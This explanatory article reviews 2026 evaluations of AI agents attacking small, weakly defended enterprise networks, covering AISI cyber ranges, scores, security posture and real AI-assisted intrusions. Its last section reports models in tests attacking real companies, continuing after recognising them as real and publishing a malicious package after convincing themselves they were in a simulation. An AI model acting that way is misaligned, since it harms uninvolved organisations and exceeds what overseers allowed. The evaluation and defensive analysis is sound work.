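# Autonomous AI attacks on weakly defended enterprise networks, and what they show about security posture

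## The finding, and what "weakly defended" means

An enterprise network consists of the computers, accounts and connections an organisation uses for its work. Attackers usually take over one machine first, then explore the network, collect passwords and move to other machines until they reach something worth stealing. This can take a skilled person days. Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked how well AI models can do this kind of work.

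In April 2026 AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American company Anthropic had just announced. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model "is at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided the attacker already has access to the network. How much the finding should worry an ordinary organisation depends on how many of these conditions apply to it.

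Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion in the model's system card, its report on the tests done on the model. It wrote of autonomous attacks on "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture", and gave "no active defences, minimal security monitoring, and slow response capabilities" as examples of weak posture. Anthropic credits the result to an unnamed outside tester, very probably AISI, since both accounts describe a simulated corporate network that no model had finished before. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need over 10 hours to finish it, while AISI estimates 20.

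### How an intrusion proceeds

A hypothetical surveyors' practice of 20 people has 20 laptops, a file server, a database of clients and invoices, and a gateway through which staff log in from home. It also has a domain controller, the server that checks every username and password and holds the rules on who may open what. Bigger organisations have the same components in larger numbers and usually divide the network into segments (subnets) with firewalls between them, so that a laptop in sales cannot connect directly to the payroll server. The surveyors' whole network is a single segment, and a contractor looks after it one afternoon a month.

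An attack starts with initial access, the first entry into the network. Here the bookkeeper types her password into a fake login page, and the attacker uses it to log in at the gateway. The attacker now has a foothold, an ordinary account with only the bookkeeper's rights.

Most of what follows is searching. The attacker works out which machines exist and what the bookkeeper's account can open, and finds a setup note in a shared folder with an administrator password in it. The contractor used the same password on every laptop, so the attacker can go from one machine to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. On the fourth or fifth laptop, it finds credentials the contractor left behind when he last logged in with full rights over the domain controller. From then on the attacker can read any file, take over any account, copy the client database or lock the firm out of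 its own systems. The attack works because a handful of ordinary lapses happen to connect and nobody is looking at the logs. It doesn't need a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched.

### Agents, budgets and ranges

The attacker at the surveyors' office could be an AI agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it acts, reads the result and acts again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent in the original tests on AISI's corporate network as a standard one of this kind, equipped with common penetration-testing software. Each attempt has a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write before the attempt ends. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word. The budget limits how long the agent can work and determines what the attempt costs. AISI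 allowed 100 million tokens, which is more text than any model can process at once, so the software condenses the record of earlier work as the attempt goes on. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price of a run of that length at roughly $85 for two earlier Anthropic models.

Testers use both capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges to evaluate agents. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Such a task can be very hard, but it tests a specific skill in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defence, where the agent must carry out a whole operation. AISI's range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines in four subnets. The agent must find its way around the network, steal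 credentials, move from machine to machine and take sensitive data from a protected internal database.

An agent that succeeds at isolated tasks may still fail to complete a long chain of them. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and one failure ends the attempt, it completes 32 steps in a row in only about 19% of attempts. Real agents can go back and try again, so their success depends less strictly on getting each step right the first time, but small error rates still make long chains harder to finish. The agent must also remember on step 25 what it found on step 6.

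### The qualifications, one at a time

"At least" means that the result is a lower bound, and Anthropic describes it the same way. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it hit the token limit, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with a larger budget. The lower bound applies only to this type of network. AISI cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. "Capable" means that the model can carry out such an attack, but does not imply that it can do so reliably. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

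"Autonomously" refers only to the steps of the attack. AISI's staff explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it the network access to do so. The test therefore shows what such a model could do at a person's direction, but not whether a model would start an attack on its own.

AISI does not define "small", but the range has about 20 machines, so the surveyors' office is a fair match. A hospital with several thousand machines is outside what AISI tested. It is less clear whether size protects the hospital. A large network takes longer to search, which uses more tokens, but it also has more places where someone may have left a password unprotected.

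"Vulnerable" here means that experts built the range with a sequence of weaknesses that is certain to lead from the entry point to the database. A real attacker has no such assurance and may spend the whole budget on a network whose weaknesses don't lead to anything valuable. But Anthropic lists the weaknesses as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials, which it describes as frequent in real deployments, and the surveyors have at least two of the three.

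The range was, if anything, less defended than "weakly defended" suggests. It had no human defenders and no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm elsewhere. Anthropic's examples go a little beyond this, because they include minimal monitoring and slow response. A real firm might have those, but the test had nobody to respond at all. The finding plausibly extends to such firms, since an alert read on Monday does not stop an attack that ended on Saturday. This is still an inference, because the test included no monitoring or response.

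AISI has known about this gap since at least 2025. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gave the poor representation of defensive monitoring in capture-the-flag tasks as one reason for moving on from them, and described ranges that included defensive tooling. Yet in July 2026 AISI still listed active defenders, defensive tooling and alert penalties among the features its ranges lacked. Cost may partly explain this. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, calls for tests against active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but acknowledges that such tests are significantly more complex and expensive to run.

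The last condition is that someone has already gained access. AISI's ranges begin at that point, so the April result does not cover the bookkeeper's mistake, only what can happen after the surveyors' first line of protection has failed.

### The seven parts of security posture

Anthropic's phrase "security posture" is standard in the field. *Security posture*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as the security status of an organisation's networks, information and systems. That status depends on the organisation's resources (people, hardware, software, policies) and on its ability to manage its defence and react as the situation changes. This definition is right but too broad to check a network against, so it is easier to work with seven narrower parts.

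| Part | What it concerns | At the surveyors' office |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Which systems outsiders can reach | Anyone on the internet can try a password at the gateway |
| Patching | How soon the organisation installs fixes for known flaws | Once a month, if the contractor has time |
| Configuration | Whether settings allow more than the work requires | Every employee can open the folder with the setup note |
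| Credentials | How people store, share and reuse passwords and keys | One administrator password opens every laptop |
| Segmentation | What separates one part of the network from another | Nothing does |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone records activity and looks at the record | The logs exist, and nobody reads them |
| Response | What the organisation does about an intrusion, and how fast | Somebody would ring the contractor |

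The surveyors are invented, but their failings are not limited to small firms. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) searched the network of a critical infrastructure organisation for intruders. CISA (2025) reported no evidence of any, but it did find insecurely stored credentials, administrator passwords shared across many workstations, misconfigured devices, weak separation between office and industrial systems, and insufficient logging. Because so little was logged, the lack of evidence is a weaker sign that there were no intruders. Four of the seven parts were in poor order at once, even though the organisation was careful enough to ask for the search.

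AISI's advice after the Mythos test is similar to this list. AISI recommends regular security updates, robust access controls, sound configuration and comprehensive logging. It also points organisations to Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed scheme that sets out the minimum measures an ordinary organisation is expected to have.

### Hardened and defended

Exposure, patching, configuration, credentials and segmentation determine how many openings an attacker finds, and a network with few openings is hardened. Monitoring and response determine whether anybody notices the attacker and acts in time. A network is defended if people or software do this while the intrusion is under way. An organisation can have either property without the other. If the surveyors' contractor spent a month patching everything and changing every password, the office would be much harder to break into, but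 an attacker who still got in could stay for months. If the firm instead paid a company to watch its machines round the clock, all the old holes would remain, and the outcome would depend on whether the watchers acted faster than the intruder.

AISI's sentence uses "vulnerable" for the openings and "weakly defended" for the lack of anyone watching. In the full sense, a weakly defended network has both known weaknesses left open and little or no monitoring or response. The terms are used loosely, though. AISI said its future ranges would be "hardened and defended", but the features it named all belong to defence rather than hardening: active monitoring, endpoint detection (software on each machine that flags suspicious activity) and real-time incident response. The bracketed text in Anthropic's system card also mentions only monitoring and response, so a reader who took it for a complete definition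 would miss the unpatched software and reused passwords that let the model through.

Real networks can have one of these properties without the other, though the distinction is less neat than the definitions suggest. One large infrastructure organisation with several sites was partly hardened but, in practice, not defended at all. In 2022 a CISA red team, a group that plays the attacker with the organisation's consent, spent three months testing it. CISA (2023) credits the organisation with a "mature cyber posture" and a segmented network. The team got in through deceptive emails, moved through a misconfigured server to the domain controller, and went on from site to site. Nobody detected the team at any point, even in the second phase, when it was trying to provoke a response. At one of its two target systems, the team was stopped by a request for a second proof of identity at login, a hardening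 measure that worked even though nobody had noticed the attack.

The reverse happened at a US federal agency in July 2024, this time with real attackers. The agency had endpoint detection and a security team, but two of its public-facing servers had a critical flaw that had been disclosed on 30 June. According to a 2025 CISA advisory, the attackers entered the first server 11 days after the disclosure and the second 13 days later, both within the period that federal rules allowed for patching. The detection software raised an alert on 15 July, but no one at the agency saw it. The security team noticed the intrusion on 31 July, about three weeks after it began, and then contained it. This is a good reason to count a network as defended only if somebody acts on what its detection software reports.

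A third case is harder to classify. In CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a red team entered another infrastructure organisation through a backdoor left over from an earlier security test, found keys and passwords in shared storage, and took over a domain controller about two weeks later, which gave it a route to every Windows machine in the domain. The defenders responded after CISA formally notified them of the flaw that had let the team in. Over several weeks they cut the team's access to only four machines and kept it away from many of the sensitive systems for a while, though it still reached some. Active defence slowed the attackers but could not make up for poor segmentation and credentials that anyone with a foothold could collect. CISA notes that its red teams commonly gain access to a domain controller's directory of accounts, and that few defenders can secure and monitor it quickly.

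## What AI agents do inside an undefended network

The Last Ones has no defenders like those who slowed CISA's red team. By May, AISI was describing its ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks", which is more accurate than "weakly defended", the phrase it used in its April report. Scores on the range measure how far an agent gets when the weaknesses exist and nobody interferes.

### From reconnaissance to takeover

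The agent starts with a connection to the network but, according to the technology news site The Decoder, no credentials. This is a slightly worse position than that of the intruder at the surveyors' office, whose initial access included the bookkeeper's account. AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, starting with initial reconnaissance and ending, according to The Decoder, with full network takeover.

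During reconnaissance, the agent finds which machines respond and what software they run. It must then exploit a flaw or a careless setting to take over a machine. From there it proceeds much as the intruder did at the surveyors' office. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also lists reverse engineering (taking a program apart without its source code to learn how it works) and establishing access deeper inside the network. To reach a target in another subnet, the agent usually has to go through a machine it already controls and keep track of which machines can connect to which others.

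### The scores

In AISI's first results, published in April, the best older model was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. It completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it finished in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's May figures list 3 of 10. In the same May figures, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

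By the summer, finishing the range was no longer unusual. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a new Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists four earlier models that had finished the range, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and reports an average of 28.5 steps for the most capable US models. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what their public versions would agree to do.

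| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Attempts finished | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, first count | – | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May count | – | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best model by July | – | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
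| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 | under 1% to 45% |

### How little ten attempts settle

The intervals in the last column are wide because ten attempts are very few. The first Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, but its true rate, the share it would finish if AISI could run thousands of attempts, could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would still finish three or more out of ten a little under 3% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would finish three or fewer about as rarely. The span between those two rates is the 95% confidence interval.

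This makes the ranking of models less certain than it looks. The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap across most of their length. Two models with the same true finish rate of 45% would differ by three or more finishes in about one comparison out of four. GPT-5.5's move from 2 to 3 finishes is not evidence of a real change. The newer Mythos Preview probably did improve on the first, but the main evidence is that it also finished a second range that no model had finished before.

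The lower ends of the intervals are more useful. A single finish shows that a model can complete the route, since no model completes 32 dependent steps by chance. After July, five models had finished it, but how reliably they can do so remains uncertain.

An agent's reliability matters less if the attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, a model with a 30% success rate would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and a model with a 7% rate would have about even odds over ten. On a live network, attempts wouldn't be independent. A failed attempt might make the next one harder by locking an account or alerting somebody, but it might also make the next one easier. RAND watched one AI model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. If the network has no usable route, every attempt would fail.

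### What the average leaves out

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32, and the other seven averaged about 18, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from those three attempts. Kimi K3's one finish also raised its average; its other nine attempts averaged about 15 steps.

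The steps are also unequal, since one may take a competent person five minutes and another half a day. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI had tested, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, and then stalled. AISI points out that step counts alone don't explain such a stall. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but lose track of what it is doing in a long task. The difference matters for forecasting because better note-keeping in the software around a model could fix the second problem without a new model.

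An unfinished attempt can still do harm. An agent that stops at step 18 has probably already collected credentials and taken over several machines. The network's owner would consider that a break-in, and a person could continue the attack from there. AISI counts the attempt as a failure because it is measuring complete attacks without human help.

### Why larger budgets help

Mythos Preview was still gaining steps when it reached its token limit, and a simple calculation shows why. If an agent overcomes an obstacle on 20% of tries and each try uses a million tokens, it gets past the obstacle 67% of the time with five million tokens and 89% of the time with ten million. A higher token limit also lets the agent search more machines and try something else after following a wrong idea for hours.

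A larger token budget helps only if the model has some chance of getting past each obstacle. If that chance is close to zero, extra tokens mostly produce more failed attempts, and progress levels off. According to The Decoder, this happens early with older models such as GPT-4o, while recent models keep making progress as they use more tokens. A large budget therefore helps more as models improve, and a score from an attempt with a small budget may badly understate what a current model can do.

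AISI has met the same difficulty with its shorter tasks, which it uses to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the longest task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of these tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what AISI allows on the ranges. Without the limit, success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

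More tokens presumably stop helping at some point, because each time the software condenses the record of earlier work, it may drop a detail the agent needs later. The best models had not reached that point at 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's published runs.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run pumps, valves and other physical equipment. It has only seven steps, yet it went unsolved for longer than The Last Ones. Neither the first Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 in its first test could finish it. Each range's designers evidently decide for themselves what counts as a step, so step counts from different ranges can't be compared.

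Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range before it could be properly tested on the industrial part. AISI therefore warns against concluding that the models knew too little about industrial equipment. The result doesn't show that the obscurity of a company's plant equipment would protect it.

In May, the newer Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This had been the only range on which every model had failed. With only 10 attempts, the model's success rate on it is still very uncertain.

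### Open-weight models and the price of an attempt

The US models on these ranges are closed, so the developer runs them and can refuse requests, watch for misuse or ban a user. The developer has none of these controls once anyone can download a model. In July, AISI therefore tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to find out how far such models were behind the closed ones.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. On short tasks that each call for a single skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On the ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has many short tasks but only a few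 ranges. If AISI is still right that open models do relatively worse on long attacks, they are catching up more slowly on the attacks that would matter most to the surveyors.

Kimi K3 was released in the same month and narrowed the gap. It averaged 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6 had five months earlier, and finished once. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found it much more reliable on long tasks than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the single finish that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. AISI had described Mythos Preview in almost the same words about three months before. The conclusion is fair as a claim about capability, but Kimi K3 is still far less reliable than the best closed models, and its true success rate could be below 1%.

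Then there is the price. AISI calculated what an attempt of 100 million tokens costs at the makers' advertised rates:

| Model | Cost of one 100-million-token attempt | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | about $85 | Opus 4.6 averages 16 steps |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | about level with Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker and older model |

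The $1.19 pays for one attempt, and none of the models in this table has finished the range. AISI's short tasks allow a fairer cost comparison, because AISI could limit it to tasks that both models solved every time. There, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. So models with cheaper tokens do cost less for work they can do, but a low token price doesn't help with the later stages of a network attack, which those models mostly can't do. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so an actual bill could differ from these estimates.

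### Other networks, other testers

Two private ranges are limited evidence of what agents can do on networks in general. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026 by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a larger test that anyone can download and repeat. It has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. The attack routes include 43 of these machines. The other 113 are decoys, which make the networks more realistic because most machines on a real network are of no use to an intruder. The agent gets an entry point and has to take over as much as it can within 500 actions and two hours. The testers check each machine for proof that the agent controlled it, so the scores measure progress through the networks and are more comparable to AISI's step counts than to its count of completed runs.

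GPT-5.5 scored highest, averaging 31.7% over three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 15.0%, excluding 12 runs in which it refused to continue, and four Chinese models scored between 5.7% and 13.0%. When Liu and colleagues also gave the agents a map of the network and told them about specific weaknesses in it, GPT-5.5's score rose to 46.3%. It still left more than half the work undone, so failing to find the weaknesses can't have been its only problem. A separate set of tasks, in which agents had to break into web applications from outside, was harder, and GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of them.

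The agents spent most of their effort on reconnaissance and on trying to exploit what they found, and much of that effort went into machines with nothing to exploit. An experienced tester would have considered what each machine was for and tried the promising ones first. The agents also made poor use of the access they gained. In one network they took over the company's internal wiki but didn't search it thoroughly enough to find the page with the password to the next system. The intruder at the surveyors' office got the administrator password from a similar document. Results also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.5 failed to break into one server using a ready-made attack tool, but in another attempt it wrote its own tool and got in.

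Liu and colleagues conclude that current systems "are not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". For the models they tested, this agrees with AISI's results, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in only 2 or 3 of 10 attempts. However, the two-hour limit makes their test stricter than AISI's, and an agent that spends an hour on decoys may still succeed if given more time.

A second academic test gives some evidence on whether size protects a network, which The Last Ones can't show. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes how to generate ranges automatically, and its benchmark places each of 287 attack routes in four different surrounding networks. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, completed 23.5% of the routes from end to end. Enlarging the surrounding network only moderately affected whether agents succeeded, but it increased the number of actions they took by 51% to 74% and their running time by 71% to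 84%. If this carries over to real organisations, a hospital with thousands of machines gains mostly time from its size, which helps little unless somebody uses that time to notice the intruder.

### Zero Energy

All of these results concern models from the first half of 2026 or shortly after, and they were out of date by December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a new range with stronger security controls and no route planted for the agent to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt.

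A score of 12 out of 12 is still compatible with a model that fails about one time in four, but it rules out the low success rates that earlier scores, such as 3 out of 10, left open. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, which took five months to build.

The cost was modest. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours, more than twice Liu and colleagues' time limit, so they would have recorded even that run as unfinished. The models also formed and tested hypotheses about unfamiliar services and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its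 previous ranges.

It isn't certain how soon open-weight models will follow. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects comparable abilities in open models during 2027, assuming they stay 4 to 6 months behind. In July, AISI was more careful about its own estimate, noting that open models had kept up with steady progress until February, but that this did not show whether they could repeat the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

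Zero Energy was harder than The Last Ones. Its machines had automatic protection, but as in The Last Ones, no person or AI system was there to respond to an intrusion. The models' task was narrower, because they only had to gain administrative control of one part of the network. A mistake in the setup also helped them by letting them reach protected internal services from the start, though without login credentials. AISI had intended them to take over machines on the outer edge of the network first. Mathur quotes AISI as calling the models' actual starting position "assumed compromise". In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting position inside the network and one outside it.

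## Gaining access: what the tests grant and what real intrusions show

In AISI's ranges, the agent starts inside the network. On a real network, someone has to get in first, and skill at lateral movement is useless to an attacker without that access. The harder it is to get in, the bigger the advantage the tests give the agent.

The chance of a successful attack is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over the network from there. AISI measured only the second, and the first version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose the same model could get into one in a hundred networks of that kind. A specifically targeted firm would then face a risk of about 0.3% per attack. An attacker willing to accept any victim could try 10,000 firms, get into 100 and take over 30. In real cases, who or what chose the victim therefore matters, as well as which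 weakness let the attacker in.

### The usual ways in

The surveyors' office has most of the usual openings. One is the gateway login, where an attacker can use stolen or guessed credentials, such as a password leaked from another website. This leaves much the same trace as an ordinary login. Another is an exposed service, a system that outsiders can reach although only staff need it, such as the page the contractor uses to administer the gateway.

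The gateway is an edge device, a machine on the border between the network and the internet. Edge devices have to be reachable from the internet, so when a flaw in one becomes public, anyone can try to exploit it until the contractor's next visit. Phishing targets a person instead. The fake login page probably reached the bookkeeper by email, but a caller posing as the contractor could have got the same password from her over the phone, which is called voice phishing.

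Software flaws are the most common way in, according to the newest annual reports. The American telecoms company Verizon analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches for its 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report. According to Security Point Break (2026), 31% of them began with attackers exploiting a flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Stolen credentials, which had always led the list, fell to 13%, partly because Verizon changed how it counts some forms of deception. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reports a similar share for flaws, 32%, in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The smaller shares in the table come from the executive edition of *M-Trends* (Google, 2026) and from SecurityWeek.

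| Way in | Verizon, November 2024 to October 2025 | Mandiant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Voice phishing | – | 11% |
| Email phishing | – | 6% |
| Earlier compromise by another intruder | – | 10% |

A third report seems to contradict both. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) reports that 65% of the more than 750 cases studied by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, began with an attack on identity. That category combines phishing, stolen credentials, password guessing and insiders. Mandiant's two kinds of phishing and its stolen credentials add up to only 26%, so the grouping explains some of the gap but not most of it. The companies also have different clients. The agreement between Verizon and Mandiant may be weaker evidence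 than it seems, because Verizon pools data from many contributors and both may count some of the same incidents.

The categories also leave out details useful to defenders. Exposed services have no row of their own, so if an attacker guesses the password to an administration page that should never have been on the internet, the case counts as stolen or abused credentials. "Exploiting a flaw" covers both zero-days and flaws for which a patch has existed for a year, so we can't tell from the 31% how many breaches faster patching would have prevented. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) does report that Verizon's researchers blame the rise more on organisations falling behind with patches than on attackers using AI.

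All of these figures predate Mythos Preview. Verizon's data end in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Mandiant's end in December 2025. In the full *M-Trends 2026* report (2026), Google does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and it traces the vast majority to human and systemic failures. The shares describe how people got in before capable agents were widely available, and agents may favour other routes.

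### What a foothold is worth

An attacker who can't break into a network can sometimes get access from an initial access broker, a criminal group that specialises in getting into networks and passing the access on. According to SecurityWeek, the median time between the first entry and the handoff fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's researchers think that in many cases the broker now delivers the second group's malware directly instead of advertising the access on a forum. AISI's agent starts in roughly the position of that second group, so a criminal working with a broker wouldn't need an agent that can break in.

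A foothold also tends to last. According to Google Cloud, the median dwell time (the period between the start of an intrusion and its discovery) was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, so a foothold of median length leaves plenty of time for the rest of such an attack. The comparison is rough, because an agent that tries thousands of things in a night may attract attention sooner than a patient person would. On the other hand, the median excludes undiscovered intrusions.

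For both reasons, the access that the ranges grant is probably a smaller advantage than it first appears, at least when the attacker has no particular victim in mind. But it still helps. Agents did worse in Liu and colleagues' test when they had to break into web applications from outside, and nobody has yet published a range on which agents must first deceive an employee. Evidence of agents getting in by themselves has to come from real networks.

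### People using AI

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGate is a line of firewalls that organisations also use as gateways for remote staff. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, attributes the campaign to one person or a small group with low to medium skill and probably a financial motive.

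The attacker got in without exploiting a software flaw. The devices had management pages open to the internet, weak or reused passwords, and no multi-factor authentication. The attacker's software searched the internet for such pages and tried common passwords on them. It found victims by this shared exposure, not by who they were.

The information on the devices gave the attacker a better starting position than AISI gives its agent. A FortiGate's configuration file can contain passwords for remote access, administrator credentials and a description of the network behind it. AISI's agent starts with neither credentials nor a map. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 scored higher when it was given a map and hints about weaknesses. In this respect, a test that grants only network access can be harder than a real intrusion.

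In several organisations the attacker went on to the domain controller and copied the complete database of credentials. It then targeted the backup servers, which extortionists often disable before they lock a victim's files. AWS treats this as possible preparation for ransomware but doesn't report that any followed. The 600 devices don't represent 600 fully compromised firms. Some belonged to the same organisation, and others seem to have belonged to service providers that look after many clients' networks. The surveyors' contractor could be one of those providers, in which case one weak password might expose every office he looks after.

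AI did much of the work in this attack, but the attack was not autonomous because a person guided it throughout. The attacker used at least two commercial language models, one mainly to plan and write tools and the other as a second adviser. In one case, the attacker submitted a victim's complete internal layout, with working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more systems.

The plans often failed when the network wasn't as the model had assumed. The attacker's own notes list services the victims had patched, connections they had closed and flaws that didn't apply to their systems. In one final assessment, the attacker described a victim's main systems as "well-protected". When a plan failed, the attacker could not repair the failed tool or think of another approach, and moved on to easier targets.

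This is good evidence that ordinary hardening can send an AI-assisted attacker elsewhere. It is unusually direct because it comes from the attacker's notes rather than a victim's guess about why an attack stopped. It is less certain how far this extends to other attackers. Some of the failures happened because the person lacked skill, and an agent that can build and repair its own tools, as GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy, would not fail for that reason. The attacker also had no reason to prefer one victim over another.

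Amazon found the campaign because the attacker had left attack plans, credentials and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. In its account, Amazon does not mention any victim who noticed an intrusion before then.

State-sponsored attackers have also used AI. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* describes Verizon's report as covering the first year in which researchers documented an AI-executed, state-sponsored attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude models. "AI-executed" suggests that people did less of the work than in the FortiGate campaign, but people still chose the targets. The public learned of the espionage campaign from Anthropic, which ran the model and could see how people used it. No outside company can see that activity when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

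### Agents that found their own targets

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of the runs led to intrusions, four of them at the same organisation.

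The tests were capture-the-flag tasks run with Irregular, the company that also assessed Kimi K3. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access and everything around it was a simulation, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

In the most serious intrusion, the name of Irregular's invented target company happened to match the web address of a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and attacked it instead. Over four runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

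Mythos 5 got into a real security company that had no connection to its task. It uploaded a malicious package to a public registry of Python software, under a name it expected the fictional company in its task to install. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to the security company, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing such a package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

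In the remaining case, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 alternatives on the internet and broke into one company's application. The application displayed credentials on a page meant for developers and had a well-known type of flaw in how it handled database requests. This model stopped when it worked out that the application was real, though Anthropic concedes that it should have stopped sooner.

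None of these intrusions required a sophisticated flaw. According to Anthropic, the models used weaknesses such as weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts requests without checking who sent them. All three organisations were open to the kind of attack that AISI's April finding describes, except that here the agents gained access themselves instead of being given it.

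People had told the models to break into something, but the models attacked the wrong victims because of a shared name, an automatic download and a long search. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, though it was judging its own models. It was arranging for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the transcripts. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public versions, and the company believes these safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

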